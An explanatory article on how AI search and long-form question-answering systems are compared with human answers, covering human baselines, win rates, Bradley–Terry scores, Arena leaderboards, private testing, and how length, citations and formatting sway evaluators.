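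That training produced the scoring model used to choose among WebGPT's 64 drafts. Evaluators preferred the chosen answers to single drafts from the imitation-only model 68% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, those single drafts would have beaten the contractors about 37% of the time. The 56% win rate is a fair test of the finished system, since users would get the chosen answer, but it is less informative about whether the model writes as well as a person on each attempt.

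### What does a fair human baseline need?

A study's human baseline is the set of human answers it uses for comparison. Whether that baseline is fair depends on what the researchers want to learn, but they face the same choices in every study.

Researchers should first choose writers with the expertise of the people the system might replace or assist. For everyday questions, that could be someone who is good at explaining things. For a literature review, it should be a researcher in the field, as in OpenScholar's study. Several people should write, and the study should report results for each of them if there are enough answers, so that one weak writer can't make the system look strong. It would also help to collect two human answers to some questions and compare them. A system's 60% win rate is easier to interpret if readers know whether a good human writer also scores 60% against the other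 writers.

Writers need enough time for the task. An hour may be plenty for a paragraph about screens but too little for a report that draws on dozens of papers. Researchers should publish the time taken and the pay, since someone paid per answer has a reason to hurry. Asai and colleagues report $35–40 "per person" but do not make clear whether this was per hour, per answer or for the whole job. If resources allow, giving some writers 15 minutes and others two hours would show how much the win rate depends on effort.

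The tools people should be given depend on the comparison. A study of whether a model can use a particular browser as well as a person should give both that browser, as WebGPT's study did. A study of whether users should ask the system or an expert should give the expert a normal browser and the databases they usually work with. Banning language models, as Asai and colleagues did, keeps the answers human-written. But many experts may now use such models at work, so a second group who are allowed to use them would be useful. The study should report the two groups separately.

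Human writers and systems should have the same target length before they start. They would then also both know how much detail the reader wants. Shortening the system's answers afterwards is a helpful check, but it doesn't show what the human writers would have added with more room.

Finally, writers, systems and evaluators should work from the same **instructions**. Writers need to know if evaluators will reward completeness. The paragraph writers in *RAG-QA Arena* had to include every highlighted answer, and completeness was one of the evaluators' criteria. The Reddit users did not know that anyone would compare their replies with researched paragraphs.

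The same applies to checking and selection. If editors can send a human answer back for correction, the system should be able to revise its answer too. If the system submits the best of many drafts, the researchers should at least report how it performs with a single draft. They should also publish the human answers in full, because a reader can judge a 56% win rate much better after reading them.

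## How much does a win rate depend on the questions and the rival systems?

In the invented study with four questions, removing the two weak answers, R and S, lowers P's average win rate from 75% to 50%, although P's answers stay the same. Keeping R and S and adding two more answers as poor as S would raise it from 75% to 83%.

### Which rates depend on the rivals?

A pairwise win rate counts only the comparisons between two answers, so removing the others from finished rankings leaves it unchanged. P's win rate against the human answer would stay at 50%, and the win rates against humans that Liu and colleagues report would also stay the same. But the two weaker systems in that study considerably raise the human answers' own average win rate, which is 68.25%. Against only WebGLM and the larger WebGPT, the human answers would have averaged 56%.

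This protects only the arithmetic, because evaluators who had never seen R and S might have ranked P and H differently.

Bradley–Terry scores allow for the strength of each opponent, so they depend less on the rivals than averages do, but they still depend on them. In the example, the model predicted a 58% win rate for H against P instead of the actual 50% because H had done better against Q. Without Q, it would have predicted 50%.

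A system's rank depends on the rivals most of all. On Arena's search leaderboard, Grok 4 Fast Search, a model from xAI, fell from first place to tenth in under four months while its score rose slightly:

| Date | Models on the board | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 5, 2025 | 11 | 1166 | 1 |
| December 17, 2025 | 15 | 1168 | 5 |
| January 29, 2026 | 19 | 1170 | 8 |
| February 25, 2026 | 22 | 1173 | 10 |

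By the Elo formula, Grok's average win rate against the rest of Arena's board fell from about 57% in November to about 52% in February, because most of the newcomers were stronger than the models already there. Grok had not become worse, since its lead over Diffbot's model, which stayed near the bottom throughout, was 143 points in November and 149 in February.

### The questions on WebGPT's demonstration page

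Because WebGPT had not been released, Liu and colleagues had only the questions on OpenAI's demonstration page. They also thought these questions were complicated and close to what people really ask. But OpenAI chose which questions to display, and Nakano and colleagues describe the page only as a source of further samples, without explaining how the questions were chosen.

The questions probably suited some systems better than others. The example questions that Liu and colleagues print are typical of ELI5, a dataset drawn from Reddit. About 92% of the demonstrations used to train WebGPT answered ELI5 questions, and WebGLM's training answers were for ELI5 questions too, while Perplexity.ai was a general search product.

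WebGLM's lead over Perplexity.ai was much smaller on other questions. Liu and colleagues also tested both systems on two sets of short factual questions, using at most 400 from each. WebGLM scored 60.8% on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and Perplexity.ai scored 57.3%. On Web Questions, the scores were 63.5% and 57.5%. With so few questions, the gap on Natural Questions could easily be chance. These tests measured correct answers rather than preferences, which may explain part of the contrast. Still, they are a reason not to assume that WebGLM's 43% to 21% lead in win rates against humans carries over to other kinds of question.

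How WebGPT compared with people also depended on the questions. It beat the contractors on ELI5, but on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, its answers were both true and informative only 54% of the time, below human performance. Nakano and colleagues conclude that it struggles with questions unlike those it was trained on.

WebGLM and Perplexity.ai also had two more years of web pages to use than WebGPT, because they answered in 2023 and WebGPT answered in 2021. That hardly matters for a question about why time seems to pass quickly, but it could matter for one about screen technology. Liu and colleagues don't mention any allowance for older answers, such as the ten-year rule in WebGPT's minimal procedure.

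The systems also had access to different pages. WebGPT's browser blocked Reddit, Quora and pages that repeated the question's wording. Liu and colleagues describe no such filter in WebGLM's search, and they had no control over what Perplexity.ai could read. Since ELI5 questions are public Reddit threads, WebGLM may sometimes have found the original thread and its answers.

One of WebGLM's printed answers reads like a forum comment. It explains that something goes by faster on a second viewing because your mind "breaks it up and you have intervals/milestones", and it includes a warning that a third viewing might be ruined. Liu and colleagues don't print the sources for this answer, so the resemblance doesn't prove that it came from a forum. If WebGLM often found forum threads, it had an advantage over WebGPT unrelated to how well either system writes. A fairer test would run every system in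 the same week with the same sites blocked, which is possible only if the researchers can run them all.

### Letting users choose the questions

Arena's users ask their own questions. Its researchers collected their search dataset between March 18 and May 8, 2025, in a separate tab of Chatbot Arena. Each visitor received answers from two of 13 search models, shown without the models' names and in random left-right order, and could then vote or continue the conversation. According to Contrary Research, the platform reveals the names after a vote and ignores votes cast once they are visible.

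In those seven weeks, 11,650 people from 136 countries had 24,069 conversations and cast 12,652 votes. About 58% of the prompts were in English, 12% in Russian and 7% in Chinese, and more than a fifth of the conversations included follow-up messages.

Arena's researchers emphasize that the person who votes is also the person who asked, so nobody has to guess what a Reddit user wanted to know. But people often ask because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to notice a mistake. Nearly half of the conversations ended without a vote, and the people who voted may not be typical of those who use search assistants.

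The researchers checked GPT-4.1's labels against human ones, then had it sort the prompts by purpose. Simple fact lookups made up 19.3%. The rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations, explanations or creative writing. SimpleQA, a popular test for search systems, consists entirely of short factual questions, so it covers only a small part of what these users wanted.

The mix matters because an overall win rate is a weighted average:

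W = (share of type 1 × win rate on type 1) + (share of type 2 × win rate on type 2) + …

Suppose a system wins 60% of the time on fact lookups and 45% of the time on everything else. If 19.3% of the questions are fact lookups, as in Arena, its overall win rate is 0.193 × 60% + 0.807 × 45% = 47.9%, so it loses slightly more often than it wins. In a study where half of the questions are fact lookups, the same system wins 52.5% of the time.

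Liu and colleagues ranked their systems jointly, using the same 200 questions for all of them. Arena sends each question to only two models, so some models get easier questions than others. Random assignment evens this out over thousands of votes if the models are on the platform at the same time. But if users' questions change over the months, the scores of an old model and a new one will be based on different kinds of questions.

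### One model with and without search

Arena's researchers also tested how much the setting matters by entering one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, both with and without web search.

| | General chat | Search tab |
|---|---|---|
| Who competed | The model with search against the same model without it | The model without search against other models with it |
| Contests | 544 | 315 |
| Search preferred | 143 | 126 |
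| No search preferred | 156 | 90 |
| Ties | 245 | 99 |
| Win rate for search, ties as half | 48.8% | 55.7% |
| Reported p-value | 0.244 | 0.009 |

Search helped more in the search tab than in general chat. With ties dropped, the model with search won 58.3% of contests against the model without it in the search tab, and 47.8% in general chat. If the settings didn't differ, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. This direct comparison is more convincing than testing each setting separately. Search had a significant advantage only in the search tab, but that doesn't prove that the settings differ, since the general chat result could have narrowly missed significance.

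The questions are an obvious explanation, but the two settings also differed in other ways. In general chat, the model with search competed against the same model without search. In the search tab, the model without search competed against a range of other models, some of which may have been better or worse for reasons unrelated to search. The researchers hid the search model's citations in general chat but not in the search tab, where people also expected answers from the web. A cleaner experiment would have compared the same two versions in both settings and treated citations the same way.

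The results for each type of question suggest that the questions matter. Even in general chat, users preferred the search version for fact lookups (p = 0.012). For text processing, they leaned towards the version without search (p = 0.077), which often used lists and headings. But the researchers compared eight types of question in each setting, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.006. Only the preference for search on fact lookups in the search tab (p ≈ 0.00006) meets that standard.

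The researchers conclude that search does no harm in general chat. With ties counted as half a win, the 95% interval for the search version's win rate is 46–52%, which rules out a large loss, though a small one is still possible.

### What private testing can do to a leaderboard

A public leaderboard also depends on which models and scores companies let it publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena contests among 243 models. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

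Choosing the highest score among several versions of a model makes the model look better than it is, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each score has a standard error of five points, which matches the ±10 margin Arena gives search models with about 3,600 votes. The highest of 27 such scores will be, on average, about ten points (two standard errors) too high. On the February 2026 search leaderboard, ten extra points would have moved the sixth-placed model up to third.

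That kind of luck fades if the published score uses only votes cast after the company chose a version. A company can gain a longer-lasting advantage by picking the private version that Arena's voters like most, since the versions usually differ, for example in how friendly or detailed their answers are. That model does win more often on Arena, but it may not be more useful to anyone else.

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies received far more votes and prompts than others. They estimate that Google got 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment shows how much a model can gain from training on similar questions, but it does not measure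 how much any company gained this way.

Removing models can also distort the rankings. The researchers counted 205 of the 243 models as having quietly dropped out of the contests, although the organizers officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on old questions and old rivals. If it was compared directly with few current models, the Bradley–Terry model compares it with the rest through long chains of other results, which may no longer hold.

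Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena and had complained about how seldom they appeared. The researchers disclose this, and they accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out unfinished models. They want Arena to publish every score, limit each company to perhaps three private versions at once, treat open and closed models equally when choosing which to show or retire, and list every model it removes. They believe their earlier questions helped prompt a December 2024 policy in which the organizers promised to show models at consistent rates, but they report that large differences continued.

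This criticism concerns the general chatbot leaderboard. When Arena's researchers collected their search dataset in spring 2025, they included no unreleased models and gave companies no early access to the data. Those precautions make the dataset more trustworthy, but they aren't evidence about how the live search leaderboard has been run since then.

Arena now also has a commercial interest in its relations with AI companies. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. If the companies Arena ranks are also its customers, outsiders have more reason to want every private test published.

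### Reading the leaderboards of 2026

On February 25, 2026, the top score on the search leaderboard was 1255, which CodeSOTA's *Live Elo Rankings · 22 Models* attributes to Claude Opus 4.6 Search. The top model led the second-placed model by 30 points, which predicts a win rate of only about 54% against it. Arena also publishes the range of ranks consistent with the votes, and the third-placed model, from OpenAI, could have ranked anywhere from second to seventh.

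The general leaderboard was changing quickly in late 2026. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, three new models joined in the week ending November 22. One of them, Gemini 4 Neon, entered in third place and pushed Meta's Muse Wonder to fourth. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth, and Claude Opus 4.8 left the board.

IT之家 warns readers not to compare scores across Arena's leaderboards. Each board has its own questions and rivals, so scores are meaningful only relative to others on the same board. The leader of the general board had 1527 points in November, far more than any search model had in February, but the difference doesn't show that it is a better search assistant.

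## What sways evaluators apart from the content?

Two answers can say the same things and still differ in length, layout, number of citations and position on the screen. Blinded evaluators don't know which model wrote each answer, but they can still see most of these differences. To estimate the effect of a feature such as length, researchers check across thousands of votes whether longer answers win more often than the models' scores predict.

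### Adding length to the Bradley–Terry model

Comparing the models' averages can mislead. In Arena's search votes, for example, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, yet won more often. Someone who looked only at the averages might conclude that citations put people off. The usual solution is to add the feature to the Bradley–Terry model as a covariate, an extra term beside the two models' scores:

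ln[p(A, B)/p(B, A)] = s(A) − s(B) + γz

Here z is how much more of the feature A's answer has than B's, and γ is the feature's coefficient, which researchers estimate together with the scores. A positive γ means the answer with more of the feature wins more often than the scores alone predict.

The size of γ depends on the scale of z. Arena follows the method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the group that started Chatbot Arena. For length, LMSYS begins with a proportional difference:

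(length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by only 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then normalizes these differences to make the coefficients for different features comparable. LMSYS doesn't explain how in the post, but the usual method is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. With that method, each coefficient is the change in log odds when the difference increases by one standard deviation.

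On that reading, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the coefficients into win rates. Arena's coefficient for length is 0.334. If two models have equal scores and one answer is one standard deviation longer, the longer answer should win 1/(1 + e^(−0.334)) = 58% of the time.

This isn't enough to calculate how often an answer twice as long as the other should win, because that depends on the standard deviation of the proportional difference in length. Here the proportional difference is 1/3. If the standard deviation is 0.25, that is 1.33 standard deviations, and the longer answer should win 61% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.5, it should win 56% of the time.

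### What Arena's users preferred

The last column of this table converts Arena's coefficients in the same way, for two models with equal scores.

| Feature | Coefficient | Win rate with one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, fact lookups only | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims that their citation supports | 0.29 | 57% |
| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.27 | 57% |
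| Claims that their citation contradicts | Not significant | – |

Users preferred longer answers for every type of question, but this preference was weakest for fact lookups, where a date or a name may be all they want. The number of citations affected preferences most when users asked for analysis and had no significant effect when they asked for practical guidance, such as how to fix a program.

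Long answers tend to have more citations, so evaluators' preference for one could be a by-product of their preference for the other. Arena's first analysis, of about 7,000 votes, included length, number of citations and the types of website cited in one model. Length and number of citations both remained significant, so length alone doesn't explain the preference for citations.

The most worrying result is that irrelevant citations helped an answer win almost as much as supporting ones. To measure this, Arena's researchers took about 100 conversations for each of eight types of question and downloaded the cited pages. A language model split each answer into claims and judged whether the cited page supported each claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of its work. Citations were counted as irrelevant if the page was only loosely related to the claim, or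 if the claim subtly departed from what the page said.

The researchers conclude that users don't distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones. That is plausible, but both coefficients could also reflect a preference for answers that make many claims, since these tend to have more citations of every kind. A better test would compare answers that have the same number of cited claims and differ only in how many of those claims the sources support. The failure to find a penalty for contradictions is even weaker evidence, because a sample of about 800 conversations could easily miss such a penalty if contradictions are rare.

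### What researchers preferred

SciArena works much like Arena, but its voters are researchers and its questions concern scientific literature. When a researcher submits a question, the platform searches a database of papers for up to 40 passages and 20 abstracts, and keeps the best 30. It gives the same 30 to two randomly chosen models, and each writes a long answer with citations. The researcher then votes for one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad. The first phase involved 102 researchers from engineering, healthcare, the natural sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. By January 11, 2026, Zhao and colleagues had collected 20,832 votes on 47 models.

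In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 of these comparisons, leaving out ties and pairs in which both answers were bad. Their mixed-effects model extends the same approach to let results vary by model, pair of models, subject and type of question, so that one unusual group doesn't drive the estimates.

The number of citations is measured separately from their diversity. If a share pᵢ of an answer's citations goes to source i, their diversity is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Four citations to the same paper score 0. Four citations to four different papers score 2, and so do eight citations with two to each of those papers.

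Hou and colleagues also analyzed 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions. In these comparisons, 31 evaluators who had PhDs or were working towards them judged answers from two models. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning rose when each feature increased by one standard deviation, with 95% intervals.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
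|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.05) |
| Diversity of sources | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | – | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |

Researchers on SciArena were less likely to choose an answer with more citations, the opposite of the Arena result. They seem to have preferred a wider range of sources, though the evidence from SciArena alone is weak (p = 0.043, with five features tested). The ResearchQA result is in the same direction and much clearer.

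The measured effect of length differs between the two sets. The large effect in ResearchQA may have little to do with length itself, because every comparison was between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and the analysis did not include a separate score for each model. If one model wrote longer answers and people preferred it for another reason, that preference would show up as an effect of length. SciArena provides better evidence because its analysis covered 23 models and accounted for the quality of each.

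### Why do the two platforms disagree about citations?

The shared documents may be the most important difference. On Arena, each system does its own search, so an answer with many citations may come from a system that searched more thoroughly. One of Perplexity's models won 63.9% of its contests when it used more web content and 57.6% when it used less. More web content also led to more citations, so part of Arena's citation effect could be a preference for better-researched answers. On SciArena, both models have the same 30 passages, so extra citations aren't evidence that a model found more.

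The voters also differ. Researchers cite papers in their own work and may see a long string of references as padding. They may also trust different sources from Arena's voters. In a small user study by Zhao and colleagues, four researchers compared SciArena with commercial assistants and considered the blogs and media articles that the assistants sometimes cited less trustworthy. Arena's voters leaned slightly towards answers that cited blogs and forums, technical sites or social media, and away from those that cited Wikipedia. Arena's researchers looked at losing answers that cited Wikipedia and suggest that its articles are often too broad for the question or too old for news.

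Access to the sources is a less likely explanation, because voters on both platforms could open them. But researchers may have opened them more often, or already known the papers.

Different controls explain some, but probably not all, of the conflict. Hou and colleagues estimate the effect of more citations while holding diversity constant, so their figure describes citing the same sources more often. Arena's figure does not adjust for diversity, so it includes the benefit of citing more sources. But the two SciArena effects still add up to −3.5 + 1.8 = −1.7 points for an answer one standard deviation higher on both citations and diversity. Hou and colleagues also controlled for content missing from the other answer, and Arena did not.

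Finally, SciArena's citations take up more space than the compact links in Arena's answers. They give authors and years, and four or more in a row can interrupt a sentence for most of a line. This can't be the whole explanation, because ResearchQA's evaluators also preferred fewer citations, even though its answers commonly used bracketed numbers.

Both groups of researchers stress that all of these estimates are correlational. The estimates don't show what would have happened if someone had added or removed citations and left the rest of the answer unchanged.

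### Experiments that change only the citations

Two experiments did make that change, though they measured trust in a single answer rather than a choice between two.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. They randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations. For some people, the citations linked to relevant pages that a search engine had found after the chatbot wrote its answer. For others, they linked to pages found for earlier participants' questions, which were usually unrelated to their own.

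People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. People checked a citation, by hovering over it to see the address, in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). They trusted the answers they checked less, but it is unclear whether suspicion led them to check or what they found made them suspicious.

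In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 US adults read answers from Google's AI Overviews to a fixed set of questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Adding references raised trust on average, and invalid or invented references raised it as much as valid ones. The increase was significant for three of the nine questions, those on inflation, jobs lost to AI and civilian oversight of the police.

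Only Ding and colleagues found a penalty for bad citations, perhaps because the studies used different kinds. An address taken from another question looks wrong immediately, while a made-up reference on the right subject may look fine until someone opens it. Each of Ding and colleagues' participants also saw only one kind of citation, so a single odd address could have made them distrust the answers that followed.

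Both experiments support Arena's concern that citations can bring an answer undeserved credit, but they are weaker evidence that more citations are better. Answers on Arena had about six citations on average, well above the range in which Ding and colleagues found any gain. This is another reason to suspect that the number of citations on Arena partly reflects how well the systems searched.

Li and Aral also varied what people saw around an answer. Participants were less willing to share the same information when it was labeled as AI-generated than when it appeared as ordinary search results. They also trusted it less, but that difference did not hold up in a stricter statistical check. Participants trusted an answer less when a note indicated that few users had found it helpful than when it indicated that most had. Trust also fell when colored highlights showed how certain the AI was, even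 when some of them marked high certainty. If preferences follow trust, studies that compare human and AI answers need to hide who wrote each one, and a system that shows its uncertainty could lose votes for doing so.

Hou and colleagues tested four language models as judges by altering the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and leaving its text unchanged. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made the models 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to choose that answer. Wrong years in the past had a larger effect than impossible years in the future, which suggests that the models were not simply checking whether the references made sense. Running the same test on people would show how closely they read a reference list before they vote.

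### Order, formatting and fluency

Evaluators may favor the answer they read first or the one they read most recently. In SciArena, answer A won 9,107 votes and answer B won 9,392, so B won 50.8% of the votes that chose a side. If the platform assigns positions at random, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and any effect of order is very small, equivalent to adding ln(9,107/9,392) = −0.03 to A's log odds in every comparison.

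Arena and Liu and colleagues both placed answers at random, which prevents order from consistently favoring one system, though order can still add noise. An order effect could be larger with five answers than with two, because an evaluator may be tired by the fifth.

Formatting matters less than it first appears. On Chatbot Arena, LMSYS estimated coefficients for length, lists, headers and bold text, both separately and together:

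| Feature | Length only | Formatting only | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 |
| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 |
| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Bold text | – | 0.056 | 0.019 |

The coefficient for lists falls by almost three-quarters once the model includes length. Answers with lists tend to be long, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for long answers.

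SciArena removes formatting differences between answers instead of adjusting for them. Zhao and colleagues tell the models to write plain text, then use another language model to make the formatting consistent. This may partly explain why length had no clear effect there, since a long answer without headings or lists is harder to skim.

Fluency is harder to measure than length or layout. For *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million comparisons of long answers from earlier collections. They scored both answers in a sample of about 5,000 pairs for nine qualities, then fitted a model that predicts the human choice from the differences in scores. Language models supplied several of the scores, including those for coherence, fluency and completeness.

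| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

If each weight applies to one point on a five-point scale, as the method suggests for most of the scores, an answer that leads by one point in coherence should win 64% of the time, compared with only 52% for a one-point lead in fluency. People apparently cared far more about how well the parts of an answer fit together than about how smoothly each sentence read. But fluency may have rarely decided between answers because nearly all of them were fluent enough.

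People may still prefer relevant answers despite the negative weight for relevance, because each weight describes the effect of one quality with the other eight held constant, and a relevant answer will usually be more complete and coherent too. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers scored well for relevance but lost anyway. The low weight for factuality may also be misleading, because an inaccurate automatic score predicts choices poorly even if people care about the quality it is meant to measure.

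About 70% of the sample came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange rather than blind comparisons. Forum readers can see who wrote a reply and how many votes it already has. Early replies also have longer to collect votes, so a reply counts as preferred in the dataset only if it scored higher than one posted earlier.

The nine qualities together predicted 68% of human choices, while GPT-4o predicted 69% from reading the answers. Random guessing would get 50%, so the list is missing much of what decides a vote. Some of what is missing may be unpredictable, since people often disagree about the same pair.

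### What does adjusting for style remove?

Once researchers have a coefficient for length, they can estimate how a system would do if its answers were as long as everyone else's. Chatbot Arena's organizers, LMSYS, call this style control. When they applied it to the leaderboard in 2024, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emojis and emotional tone to the features being controlled for.

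Controlling for length, citations and types of source also brought the search models closer together in Arena's first analysis. It lowered the scores of the top six models and left the rest largely unchanged. Evaluators may have preferred those six for their style, or the six may have written longer answers with more sources because they had found more information.

Suppose model A beats model B 70% of the time, and A's answers are always 1.5 standard deviations longer. A's lead in log odds is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. With Arena's length coefficient of 0.334, length accounts for 1.5 × 0.334 = 0.50 of that lead. The remaining 0.35 corresponds to a win rate of 59% after adjusting for length.

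If A's extra sentences are padding, 59% is the better measure of its content. But if B names one cause of a traffic jam and A explains three, the extra sentences are the reason to prefer A, and the adjustment subtracts real quality. LMSYS gives the similar example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Arena gives the same warning about tone, since cheerful answers may also tend to be good.

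Giving each model its own score only partly separates the effect of length from that of content. The length coefficient then depends mostly on what happens when a model writes more than usual, rather than on differences between wordy and terse models. But a model may write more than usual because the question gives it more to cover.

Hou and colleagues tried to separate the effect of content from that of length by measuring how much of each answer's content was missing from its rival. On SciArena, where researchers vote, this extra content raised an answer's chance of winning, while length had no significant effect of its own. However, the measure is crude because it compares the meaning of the two texts and counts a false or pointless addition the same as a useful one.

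Length swayed most of the language models that Hou and colleagues tested more than it swayed human evaluators. On the same SciArena pairs, three of the four models were 9 to 11 points more likely to choose an answer for each standard deviation of extra length, even after the adjustment for content. The exception was a model trained specifically to judge answers. A benchmark that replaces human evaluators with a general-purpose model may therefore need style control more than the human study did.

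An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing an answer's length while keeping its main points. Asai and colleagues did much the same when they shortened OpenScholar's answers, and the result changed little.

Length may also have affected the ranking by Liu and colleagues, in which Perplexity.ai's answer about black screens was far shorter than WebGPT's. If Perplexity.ai's answers were usually that short, adjusting for length would probably raise its 21% win rate against humans. But we still couldn't tell whether evaluators had marked its answers down for being brief or for leaving things out.

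## Which qualities does an overall preference reflect?

An evaluator who ranks answers on several qualities at once has to decide how much each one counts. Two people can therefore agree about every quality of two answers and still prefer different ones. Suppose Ana and Ben both give these invented scores out of 10:

| | Correctness | Informativeness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 7 | 4 | 9 |
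| Answer B | 7 | 8 | 6 |

Ana gives truthfulness 60% of the weight and the other two qualities 20% each, so A beats B by 7.6 to 6.6. Ben gives informativeness 60% and the others 20% each, so B beats A by 7.4 to 5.6.

If 60% of evaluators think like Ana, A's win rate is 60%. With a different mix of evaluators it could be 40%, even though all evaluators agreed on each answer's scores.

How raters weigh the qualities matters only when each answer is better on some of them. A win rate alone doesn't show whether that is the case.

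### WebGLM's win rates and its scores for each quality

Liu and colleagues collected both rankings and separate ratings, so their results give some idea of which qualities were associated with a high win rate. Correctness and fluency are scored from 0 to 3, and the truthfulness score is the average of yes-or-no ratings.

| System | Win rate against humans | Correctness | Truthfulness | Fluency | Repetitive answers |
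|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, 175 billion parameters | 45% | 2.889 | 0.975 | 2.457 | 8.7% |
| WebGLM | 43% | 2.810 | 0.998 | 2.829 | 2.1% |
| Perplexity.ai | 21% | 2.321 | 0.975 | 2.718 | 3.2% |
| WebGPT, 13 billion | 18% | 2.102 | 0.872 | 2.692 | 5.1% |

Ranking the systems by correctness gives the same order as ranking them by win rate, with the same large gap between second and third place. The fluency ranking is different, since the system with the highest win rate was the least fluent.

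The most useful comparison is between the larger WebGPT and Perplexity.ai. They tied on truthfulness, and WebGPT was less fluent and more repetitive, yet its win rate was 24 points higher. Evaluators apparently cared more about its lead in correctness, or about something the ratings didn't cover. But its lead in correctness was about twice its deficit in fluency, so the result doesn't establish that evaluators gave a point of correctness more weight than a point of fluency.

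WebGLM's lead over Perplexity.ai shows less about how much each quality counted, because WebGLM scored better on all four. Perplexity.ai also scored better than the smaller WebGPT on all four, and led by ten points in truthfulness, but its win rate was only three points higher. Chance could explain the small gap in win rate, or evaluators may have missed many of the smaller WebGPT's falsehoods. Perplexity.ai's answers may also have been too brief.

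Truthfulness could still have affected the win rates. Three of the four systems scored above 0.97 for truthfulness, so they varied little, and the system with the most false answers came last. The scores also cover only the answers that evaluators felt able to judge.

The correctness score also covered omissions and factual errors, so it was partly an overall judgment. This gives correctness an advantage over the other qualities in this comparison and may explain some of its match with the rankings.

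Four systems are also too few to show much about which qualities preference reflects. They can be ranked in 24 different orders, so a quality unrelated to preference would rank them in the same order as the win rates 1 time in 24. Liu and colleagues rated answers on six qualities. If all six were unrelated to preference and to each other, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one matched the win-rate order.

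The ratings also covered more questions than the ranking, and evaluators could see citations only while rating. Liu and colleagues report no ratings for the human answers, so readers cannot check whether those answers won because they were more correct. They also report no score for how informative each answer was. The larger WebGPT had the most informative sources, followed by WebGLM, but a system can find an informative source and use little of it in its answer.

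Finally, averages for whole systems can make every quality look decisive. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), users rated 776 conversations with seven AI models, overall and on four qualities. Across individual conversations, each quality's correlation with overall satisfaction was between 0.63 and 0.78. When the researchers averaged the ratings for each model, all four correlations were about 0.95 or higher. A model that is good at one thing is usually good at the others, so averages for each model can't show which quality users cared about. Liu and colleagues could have run a better test on their own data by checking, for each question, whether the answer with the higher correctness score also ranked higher.

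### The reasons experts gave

Another approach is to ask evaluators why they chose an answer. Xu and colleagues did this in 2023 with 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, who each had at least a bachelor's degree in their field. The experts compared pairs of answers to Reddit questions. Reddit users wrote both answers in some pairs, and GPT-3, without web search, wrote one of the answers in the rest. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each pair and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice.

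The experts preferred GPT-3's answers to popular human ones 61.8% of the time, averaging the rates of the seven fields. Counting all 145 judgments equally gives a lower rate, 54%, because history had the most judgments and its experts chose GPT-3 only 24% of the time. In economics and law the rate was 90%. With 10 to 15 questions per field, the differences between fields are only rough estimates.

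Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 that WebGPT's contractors had written for their own comparisons of human and model answers. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 and the contractors in 20. Completeness decided the choice for 12 experts and 6 contractors. Contractors more often based their choice on whether an answer was concise or gave specific details. Ease of understanding decided the choice equally often in both groups, and more often than any other quality.

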